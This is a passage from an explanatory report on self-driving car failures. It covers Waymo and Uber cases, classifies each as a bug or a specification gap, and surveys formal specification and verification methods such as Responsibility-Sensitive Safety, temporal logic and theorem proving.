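The NTSB attributed the probable cause to the operator, who had been looking at her phone, rather than to the software. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. That finding helps explain the delay, because Uber was relying on a person to handle the emergencies that its software did not.

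### Moving off beside a school bus

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. In autumn 2025, some driverless Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

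Waymo's cars already had this feature and had not behaved this way before, so the feature alone does not explain the fault. The company traced the change to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle, and the old feature then moved it on.

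Two acceptable parts can combine badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the feature moves the car whenever the predicted probability that it is blocking a bus is above 0.5. Beside a bus that is loading children, the old prediction method gives 0.2, so the car stays still. The new method is more accurate in ordinary traffic but gives 0.6 here, so the car drives off. Programmers who checked each part separately would miss the problem, because the feature is unchanged and the new method has better average scores. To catch it, they would have had to test the two together beside a stopped school bus.

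The corrected software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. If it had used that ranking from the start, the new predictions would have done no harm here. The fault is therefore best described as a gap in the specification about which requirement comes first. That gap had no effect until an update exposed it. Waymo did not explain why the new method produced the wrong result beside school buses, and left the box for the cause empty. The cause could be an ordinary coding mistake in the prediction software, but a limit of the method is just as likely, as in the 2023 collisions with the towed pickup, where the software also mispredicted another vehicle's motion.

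Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October 2025, after noticing that its cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

### School-bus incidents after the fix

The local school districts counted more cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta since May, the latest on 11 November. The August release can't have caused any that happened before it. In Austin, Texas, the school district had recorded 20 cases by early December, and a spokesman told CBS News that one citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that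 the district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car in Austin was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on a five-lane road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise it from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

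The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. On this account, the software behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. The perception system may have been too uncertain about the lights to manage without help, which would be a functional insufficiency. Letting a single answer send the car past an extended stop arm could also count as a specification gap. The account does not involve the feature for getting out of a bus's way, so the November fix could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this.

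The regulator, NHTSA, defines the problem more broadly than Waymo does. In its information request, NHTSA asked about any car that passed a school bus while the stop arm was out. Waymo's recall covers one reason a car might do this. Waymo could remove that reason from every car, and its cars could still pass stopped school buses for other reasons.

NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* dates it to 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused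 the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

The fix did not end the behaviour. Most incidents came after it, but that period was also much longer than the one before. Waymo's first known case, on 22 September 2025, came eight weeks before the company finished the update, and the query opened almost a year after that. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there had been 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 21 in the roughly 40 school weeks that followed. More than half would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths, from 2.5 to about 0.5. The real figures could be better or worse, and a fair comparison would also need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each period.

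### Slowing for a flood without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The recall for this defect covers 3,791 vehicles.

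The car detected the water, so its perception system worked at least in part. A recent programming error also seems less likely because the recall covers software from March 2022 to April 2026, including two generations of Waymo's system, whereas the school-bus recall covers less than three months of releases.

The software's intended behavior is less clear. Waymo may never have specified that a car on a fast road must stop for such water, which would be a specification gap. Its engineers may instead have chosen slowing on purpose, because a car that stops in a fast lane for every large puddle risks being hit from behind. Or the specification may have required a stop and the code failed to produce one, which would be a bug. Waymo left the box for the cause empty. A specification gap seems the most likely explanation, because the filing describes slowing without stopping as a general response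 on faster roads, but the public evidence can't rule out a bug.

The car could probably have stopped. Braking from 40 mph at 6 m/s² takes about 27 metres, and more on wet tarmac. The filing does not give the distance at which the car detected the water.

IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) called the problem a "software defect", yet Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from floods. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather rules to stop them from driving when and where there was a high risk of flooding on fast roads. This narrowed the operational design domain, so the cars should meet deep water less often, but they would respond to it as before. NHTSA noted in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and required an amended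 report describing it.

### An officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car came to a junction where police officers were directing traffic. The fullest account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a second-hand summary of Waymo's filing for recall 26E087 by the car-news site AutoSpies. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

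The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car followed an officer's directions, that something temporarily obstructed the officer, and that a collision then occurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

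AutoSpies comments that the car seemed to forget the officer's order, but a simple rule could produce that result without any memory failing. Suppose the software stops the car while it detects an officer signalling "stop", and otherwise lets the car go when the junction is clear. If a lorry hides the officer, the software no longer detects the signal, and the car sets off once the junction is clear. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded a pedestrian's past positions. Under the supposed rule, the software would have treated the officer's order as lasting only while the officer was visible.

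A better rule would keep the car still until an officer waves it on, but if the officer had finished work and walked away behind the lorry, the car would block the junction indefinitely. Engineers would have to decide how long an order lasts, what else can cancel it, and whether another officer can replace the one who gave it. According to AutoSpies, NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, and this was partly why the filing became public so late. If so, the right behaviour was still unsettled, which suggests a gap in the specification. But if Waymo had already required its cars to remember an officer's order and the program lost it, a bug caused the collision.

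### How many of the cases were bugs

Classifying these cases depends on the company's specification, which outsiders rarely get to read. For each case, the table gives the description that best fits the public evidence and lists what else would have to be true for the failure to be a bug in the strict sense.

| Case | Best fit | What would make it a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stop | Deliberate behaviour | Nothing: the feature worked as Tesla designed it |
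| Tesla's chip communication | Implementation fault | It was one |
| Uber in Tempe | Specification gap, deliberate delay and functional insufficiency together | For the lost history only, a requirement to keep it |
| Waymo and school buses | Specification gap exposed by an update | A coding mistake in the new prediction method |
| Waymo and the flooded road | Probably a specification gap | A requirement to stop for such water on fast roads |
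| Waymo and the hidden officer | Probably a specification gap | A requirement to go on obeying an officer who is out of sight |

The phrase "only bugs" clearly fits one of the six cases, which was included because it is a bug. It would fit four if every doubtful Waymo case turned out to involve a coding mistake, but it still would not fit the rolling stop or most of what went wrong in Tempe. Because the six cases were picked for what they illustrate, they can't show how common each kind of failure is across the industry. Recalls are also a skewed source, because a company that finds a coding error in testing corrects it before the software reaches the public.

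Other filings give too little detail to classify the problem as a bug or a design choice. In a 2023 recall of FSD Beta, Tesla acknowledged that some manoeuvres might break local traffic laws or customs, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". For Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first cause concerns how the software ranks dangers and the second concerns what it perceives, so they call for different repairs.

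The form has no field for what the specification required when the car went wrong. If Waymo added one sentence on this, readers could probably tell whether the flooded-road and hidden-officer failures were bugs. They might also learn that the company had written no requirement for either situation.

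## What a formal specification of safe driving fixes and leaves open

Even if a company published its requirements, they would settle whether a failure was a bug only if everyone read them the same way. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) warns that a developer may satisfy one interpretation of a vague requirement and later find that the regulator interprets it differently.

A formal specification states a requirement in mathematics or logic, so that it is definitely true or false of any given drive. For example, "keep a safe distance" could be formalised as "the gap in metres is always at least twice the speed in metres per second". Two people with the same measurements of a drive will then agree on whether the car complied. A mathematical proof about driving software needs a formal specification because it must show that the requirement follows from the program and some equations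 of motion, and "drives safely" can't be derived from those until someone defines it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a formal definition of careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a driving-technology company owned by Intel. They leave functional safety to ISO 26262 and deal with what they call nominal safety, meaning whether the car makes safe decisions when everything is working without error.

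Its legal starting point is the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It does not require them to prevent every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on all sides, cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build it from five rules:

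1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not assume that others will give way just because they should.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

To make the rules formal, they define when a situation counts as dangerous and how each car must then respond.

### The following distance

For the first rule, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. The calculation uses six quantities:

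- *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- *ρ* (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most that the rear car accelerates during that time.
- *b*min is the least deceleration that the rear car then achieves.
- *b*max is the greatest deceleration of the front car.

During the response time, the rear car travels *v*r·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*r + *a*·*ρ*. Braking from that speed takes a further (*v*r + *a*·*ρ*)²/(2·*b*min). The front car travels *v*f²/(2·*b*max) before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

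*d* = *v*r·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*v*r + *a*·*ρ*)²/(2·*b*min) - *v*f²/(2·*b*max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*min is 4 m/s² and *b*max is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car travels 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 40.4 metres.

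The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop. This is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear car, as the proof assumes. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

### What the theory proves

When the gap falls below *d*, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is still too small.

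Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. At the moment the situation becomes dangerous, the gap is just large enough for the rear car to stop in time, so the cars can't collide during that episode. When the episode ends, the gap is safe again, and the same argument covers the next one, however long the drive lasts. The result depends on the front car never braking harder than *b*max and never rolling backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

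A similar calculation covers sideways distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a road with several parallel lanes responds properly, no cars collide, which they call "utopia". On real roads many drivers do not follow RSS, so the fifth rule requires the car to swerve or brake when another driver fails to respond, if it can do so without breaking the other rules.

RSS is also designed so that a computer can check its rules quickly. Suppose it required a car to speed up a little whenever another approached fast from behind. If the vehicle in front were braking at the same time, the car would be required to both speed up and slow down. RSS avoids such conflicts on an ordinary multi-lane road, so the software can work out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit. Junctions need extra definitions because the responses to cars on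 two crossing routes can conflict.

Even the familiar rule that "whoever hits from behind is responsible" needed revision. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, most people would blame the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore defined safe distance separately for cars moving towards each other.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose rain reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared and the other values stay the same. The required gap rises to 58.8 metres. If the software still assumes 4, it will keep a gap of 40.4 metres and calculate that this is safe. If the front car then brakes fully, the rear car will hit it at 10.5 metres per second (about 38 km/h). The code evaluates the formula correctly, but the car crashes because the assumed braking was too high for the wet road.

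Rain normally affects the lead car too. If that car cannot brake harder than about 4.6 metres per second squared, a gap of 40.4 metres is still enough. The danger therefore arises when the two cars have different grip. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a lead car braking on a cleared tyre track in snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. A boulder could also fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes, or the lead car could swerve away and reveal a much slower vehicle close ahead.

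Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under different braking assumptions. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) and the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, the gap is 40.5 metres. It grows to 100 metres if the rear car can manage only 0.3 g, and to 695 metres at 0.05 g, their figure for bad ice. Always keeping a 695-metre gap would be impractical on dry roads.

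Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat and dry" or "icy hill". Engineers can prove that a gap is sufficient within each domain. A separate part of the software then uses maps, weather reports and its own measurements to select the one that applies. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right domain, and they leave the full mathematics of that selection to future work.

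The same paper identifies collisions that the original formula misses. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared but the front car at only 4. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But while the rear car is responding and beginning to brake, it gains 1.9 metres on the front car. If the gap was 1 metre, they collide before reaching their calculated stopping places. Koopman and colleagues add terms to the formula to cover such cases. Intel paid for the research and employed Weast, so the correction comes partly from RSS's own backers.

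Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already responded to the criticism about road conditions, writing that RSS's parameters could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also defends RSS, arguing that any useful car has to make assumptions about other road users, as human drivers do, and that developers can adjust RSS to local expectations. Adjustable parameters are a good answer to the objection that one set of numbers cannot suit every road, but they do not help a car that fails to detect ice. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, still lists road surfaces, slopes and uncertain perception among the things RSS does not consider.

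### Who chooses the numbers

A developer could make the formula safer by assuming that the front car can stop instantly. In the example, this would raise the required gap from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. With cars 5 metres long, the capacity of one lane would fall from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

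The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has done part of this work. Its standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a safety model for an ADS must consider. The *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts assuming that others could jump sideways into the road at any moment with considering only what is "reasonably foreseeable". A companion document, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, describes ways to find values for the assumptions in a given setting. IEEE 2846 specifies which assumptions developers must consider, but a developer in Phoenix and another in Munich can still choose different values of *b*max.

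Official advice to human drivers gives a different definition of a safe distance. The UK's Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. With the parameters used above, the two definitions agree at 72 km/h and diverge at other speeds:

| Speed of both cars | RSS gap | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 14.1 m | 20 m |
| 72 km/h | 40.4 m | 40 m |
| 108 km/h | 79.1 m | 60 m |

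On a wet road, the Code at least doubles the gap, to at least 80 metres at 72 km/h, compared with the RSS figure of 58.8 metres. Either rule is precise enough for a proof, but a car can satisfy one while breaking the other.

### A traffic rule in temporal logic

RSS covers collisions and leaves out most traffic law. Researchers often write legal rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A first attempt at the stop-sign rule might be:

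G (near → (¬cross W stopped))

The formula requires that whenever the car is near the stop line, it does not cross until it has stopped. G means "always", the arrow means "if ... then", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if that ever happens". "Near" is true within 30 metres of the stop line, "cross" is true while the car is crossing it, and "stopped" is true when the car's speed is below 0.1 metres per second.

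This formula can have a loophole. Suppose three cars are queuing at the sign and the self-driving car stops behind them, 20 metres from the line. The queue then clears. If "near" is true only until the car stops, or if the monitor starts a new check only when the car enters the 30-metre zone, the stop in the queue satisfies the rule and the car may cross the line without stopping again. As written, with G, the formula is stricter, because it applies again at every later moment when the car is near the line. But this makes it too strict. A car that stops correctly at the line and pulls away is still near it and no longer stopped, so crossing would violate the formula.

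An engineer can fix both problems by replacing "near" with "enter", which is true only at the moment the car comes within 30 metres, and by counting the car as stopped only if it is within 2 metres of the line. The corrected formula lets the car pull away after a proper stop and does not accept a stop further back in the queue. Each version looks like a fair translation of "stop at stop signs", but a valid proof about the wrong one would be useless.

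A car that stops at the line and never moves again also satisfies the corrected formula. Engineers can rule this out by requiring that the car eventually crosses, but that requirement may be impossible to meet. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop. If each car strictly follows the right-of-way rule, they all wait for each other indefinitely, although no car has done anything wrong.

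Sifakis and Harel cite several projects that have formalised parts of traffic law, including rules for motorways and for junctions without signals. Software can check whether a car follows such rules, either in simulation or on the road as it drives. Researchers have also begun to use language models to translate traffic rules into formal logic. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) does this with metric temporal logic, which can express time limits. The method is intended to keep a person involved, which seems wise, since a model could easily produce the faulty stop-sign formula in correct notation. A model can also translate "give way to anyone waiting to cross" with an undefined term such as "waiting_to_cross", which someone still has to define.

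### When two rules conflict

Suppose a lorry has broken down on a two-way road with a solid centre line. The car must not cross the line, and it must not block the road without good reason. If the software treats both rules as absolute, no action satisfies them.

Lawmakers deal with some of these conflicts by writing exceptions. In Great Britain, the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. The Code doesn't mention a fallen tree, but the underlying regulations have a wider exception for circumstances outside the driver's control. A human driver would apply that exception to the tree without much thought, but a programmer has to decide in advance which circumstances count.

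Another approach is to rank the rules, as Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In a rulebook, each rule scores every possible drive by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. The designers rank some rules above others and may leave some pairs unranked. A drive that does worse on one rule can still be preferable if it does better on a higher-ranked one.

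With invented numbers, the car behind the lorry might have these options:

| Option | Speed of collision with oncoming car | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the lorry to move | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | 0 | 30 m | 8 seconds |
| Cross at once | 10 m/s | 30 m | 0 |

Any sensible ranking puts avoiding collisions first, which rules out crossing the line immediately. If the rule against crossing the line comes next, the car waits for ten minutes. If avoiding delay comes next, the car lets the oncoming car pass and then crosses. If the designers leave those two rules unranked, both options are acceptable, and the specification doesn't determine which one the car will take.

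A strict ranking can also have odd results. If avoiding delay ranks above not crossing a solid line, the car would cross the line to save one second. The designers could count only delays of more than a minute, but then they would have to justify that threshold. Waymo's correction for school buses also used a strict ranking, putting staying still for the bus ahead of getting out of its way.

Traffic law also distinguishes what drivers must do from what they may do. A driver with right of way may go first but doesn't have to. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites RSS in deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, with an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. How to resolve conflicts that involve ambiguous rules and competing goals is still a research topic. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes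 work on "moral traffic agents" that would do this.

### "Reasonable" and "careful and competent"

Some legal standards deliberately avoid precise rules. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This sets a safety target and rules out comparison with an average that includes drunk and reckless drivers, but it doesn't specify how a careful and competent driver would behave at a particular place.

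On a street lined with parked cars, a child could run out from between any two of them. Koopman and colleagues point out that if every driver assumed this would happen at the worst moment, traffic would come to a standstill. Human drivers instead judge the risk from context, and slow sharply if a ball rolls into the road.

To turn that judgement into a speed limit, an engineer has to decide how far ahead the child might appear. Suppose the car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it must be able to stop within 10 metres, it can drive at up to 30 km/h. The limit falls to 19 km/h for 5 metres and about 10 km/h for 2 metres. A careful and competent driver probably uses roughly all three limits at different times of day, without being able to state the rule.

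It is also unclear whether the standard applies to a whole fleet or to each decision. A fleet might have half as many serious crashes per mile as careful human drivers, but sometimes drive into floods that any careful driver would avoid. The Act's phrase "level of safety" suggests an overall comparison, which this fleet would pass. Britain's existing offence of careless driving uses almost the same words about competent and careful drivers, but courts apply it to what one driver did on one occasion.

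In *Autonomics* (2019), Harel, Marron and Sifakis note that courts often debate whether a reasonable person would have made a particular decision in one known situation. Developers have to settle such questions in advance, for situations they can't list. Harel and colleagues doubt that the people responsible for a system can always say what it should do, even for a single situation and in ordinary language. Better notation wouldn't help in such cases, because nobody has yet decided what the system should do.

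Courts can leave "reasonable" open because they judge after the event, when they know the facts. RSS replaces the word with numbers, which makes a proof possible. If a court later finds that a reasonable driver would have left a larger gap, the proof is still valid, but for a gap that was too small.

### A pedestrian made of pixels

The rules so far use words such as "gap", "front car" and "child" without defining them in terms of the sensor data the software receives. A camera supplies only a grid of numbers. To specify perception in the same way as following distance, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly those grids that show a pedestrian.

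Any simple formula for defining a pedestrian fails. A definition based on an upright shape between 1 and 2 metres tall that moves on two legs leaves out people in wheelchairs, toddlers and anyone standing behind a parked car with only their head showing. A looser definition would also include a mannequin in a shop window or a life-sized photograph on the side of a bus. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, as a pedestrian.

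A specification could require the car to avoid anything in its path more than 20 centimetres high, whatever the object is. Lidar can measure height directly. This rule covers the wheelchair and the bicycle, but it also makes the car brake for an empty plastic bag. The car would still have to identify objects to predict their movement, because a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a postbox, may step into the road.

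Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge perception errors partly by their consequences, separating mistakes that affect safety from those that affect only comfort. If the required gap is 40.4 metres, measuring an 80-metre gap as 75 is harmless, but measuring a 38-metre gap as 43, an error of the same size, makes the software treat a dangerous gap as safe. This gives engineers a formal test of how much an error matters. They still need to know the true gap to apply it, and they still need human labels to check whether the software has correctly identified a pedestrian.

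Sifakis and Harel accept that correctness for a learned component would presumably be defined in terms of probabilities. But RSS guarantees that the car will never hit the one in front, provided its inputs are right. If the inputs are right only with some probability, any such claim about the whole car can only be probabilistic too.

### Missing success criteria

An end-to-end model does not even separate perception from driving. Harel and colleagues contrast such a model with a conventional component that must brake when the car senses a stationary obstacle and "the stopping distance at the current speed is less than 1 second". They consider this requirement well defined and easy to implement. But they find it unclear how to specify the task of a component that learned to avoid collisions from examples, either before engineers build it or when they test it.

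Their conventional example is less clear than they suggest, because it compares a distance with a time. If it means that the car should brake when the obstacle is less than one second away, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would start braking 20 metres from the obstacle. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it would need 33 metres to stop, so it would crash even if an engineer had implemented the rule faithfully.

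The lack of a complete specification also affects testing. In ordinary software, engineers can measure how much of the code their tests have run. Sifakis and Harel argue that autonomous systems have no comparable measure, largely because nobody has a comprehensive list of requirements and possible situations. A team can count the tests its car has passed, but it can't work out what share of the necessary tests they represent.

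Some requirements occur to people only when they watch the system operate. Harel and colleagues imagine a small delivery vehicle that crosses a factory yard. It reaches its destination, avoids collisions and obeys the traffic rules, but it also does things nobody had thought to forbid. It splashes people when it drives through puddles, startles them by arriving silently at their side, and wears away the grass by following the same path so precisely. One remedy they suggest for the grass is to vary the vehicle's path at random, which would deliberately make it less predictable.

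## What mathematical proof can establish about driving software

Nobody has a complete specification of good driving, but engineers can state some requirements exactly, such as "never move left while indicating right". A road test can check such a requirement for only one run. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a requirement holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

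The published proofs cover parts of a driving system, and the method depends on the part. Model checking suits decision logic with a finite number of states, theorem proving can handle continuous motion, and bound propagation works on trained neural networks. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers on proving properties of robots and vehicles. Model checking appeared in 130 and theorem proving in 18. Only 31 dealt with a learned component such as a neural network.

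### Checking every state of the decision logic

Suppose a small program manages lane changes. It has three modes: waiting, indicating and moving. It also stores the planner's latest request (none, left or right) and the state of the indicator (off, left or right), so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. A model checker starts from the initial state and works out which states can follow it for each possible request. It repeats this for every new state until it finds no more. If any state it finds violates a given requirement, the checker prints the steps that led there. If none does, no sequence of requests, however long, can make the model violate that requirement.

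Suppose this program switches on the indicator when a request first arrives, but moves the car towards the side of the latest request. If the planner requests a move to the right, then changes the request to "left" just before the car moves, the car goes left with its right indicator flashing. A tester who never changed a request halfway through would miss this, but the model checker tries every order of events.

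*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) studies a real module of this kind at the driving-software company Zenuity, where Selvaraj worked. The module takes lane-change requests from a high-level planner and passes commands to a path planner. An earlier study had found that the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right, and then move left once the right lane was clear. The 2019 paper tests the requirement that every lane change goes to the side the car has indicated.

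The researchers translated the module's MATLAB code by hand into a model with 20 variables, which allowed any of the three requests at each update. A tool called Supremica combined the model with the requirement, giving 1,522,117 reachable states. In less than a second it found a bug in the strict sense, which let the car finish a lane change on the wrong side, and it listed 43 events that led to the violation. A second model, in a language called TLA+, showed the same violation in five steps, because each step covers a whole function of the code.

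The researchers also rewrote the module in SPARK, a programming language whose tools try to prove conditions that programmers attach to each procedure. The tools proved most of the conditions but not the one about lane changes. Their output alone did not show whether the code was wrong or the tools needed extra conditions to complete the proof.

Supremica and TLA+ gave clearer results, but only for hand-made models of the software. A mistake in translating the code into a model could hide a real bug or produce a false alarm. The models also left out other traffic and run-time errors such as division by zero, which SPARK handles well. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that these methods may not be enough for the path planner, controller or sensing software, whose behaviour is continuous or probabilistic.

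Growth in the number of states also limits what proof can establish. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double that number, so 20 more could turn 1.5 million states into about 1.6 trillion.

### Proving properties of motion

A theorem prover can cover every possible position of a moving car at once, using algebra and logic. A model checker can't list them all, because there are infinitely many. For cars, researchers often use differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which a program makes decisions at intervals and physical quantities change continuously in between. The proof checker KeYmaera X uses this language.

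A short proof about braking illustrates the idea. A car at speed *v* is a distance *g* from a stationary obstacle, and it brakes with constant deceleration *b*. The gap shrinks at rate *v* and the speed falls at rate *b*. Now consider the margin

*m* = *g* - *v*²/(2*b*)

While the car brakes, *g* falls at rate *v*, and *v*²/(2*b*) also falls at rate *v*, so *m* stays constant. When the car stops, *v* is zero, so the remaining gap equals *m*. The car therefore stops short of the obstacle if *m* was positive when it began to brake. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 34 metres ahead of a car at 20 metres per second, *m* is about 0.7 metres throughout braking.

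This proof covers every speed, gap and deceleration, and doesn't require calculating the car's position at each moment. It works because *m* ≥ 0 is an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the motion if it is true at the start. Finding a suitable invariant for a realistic controller can be much harder.

A proof of this kind can also succeed for a faulty controller. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) analyse two modelling errors that can cause this and give conditions that prevent both. A safety theorem in this logic covers only the runs that the model allows. In an invented example, an engineer wants to assume that other drivers behave sensibly, and writes this as "the gap is always greater than the stopping distance". The model then excludes every run that ends in a crash, so the engineer can "prove"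 that a controller that never brakes is safe.

### Autoware's path-following controller

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied differential dynamic logic to the part of Autoware that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands. The path is a list of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed.

Autoware's calculations are too complicated for a direct proof in KeYmaera X. Ishii used a simpler model, adapted from earlier work on ground robots, in which the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions. If every choice that satisfies the conditions is safe, Autoware's choice is safe whenever it satisfies them.

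Ishii proved two properties of the model:

- If the car starts in a permitted state, it always stays within a set margin of an arc leading to the waypoint. Whenever it is close to the waypoint, its speed is within the target range.
- From any state it can reach, if the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations will bring it there at the right speed.

The second property guarantees only that a suitable sequence exists. Autoware might still choose a different one.

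To find out how often Autoware met the model's conditions, Ishii had it drive 163 tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators. One is simple, and the other, AWSIM, represents the vehicle's physics in more detail. Ishii then divided the recordings into short stretches, each ending at a waypoint. With a margin of 0.2 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

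| Outcome of a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions held throughout, and the car reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions held throughout, but the car missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| A condition failed on the way, but the car reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed on the way, and the car missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
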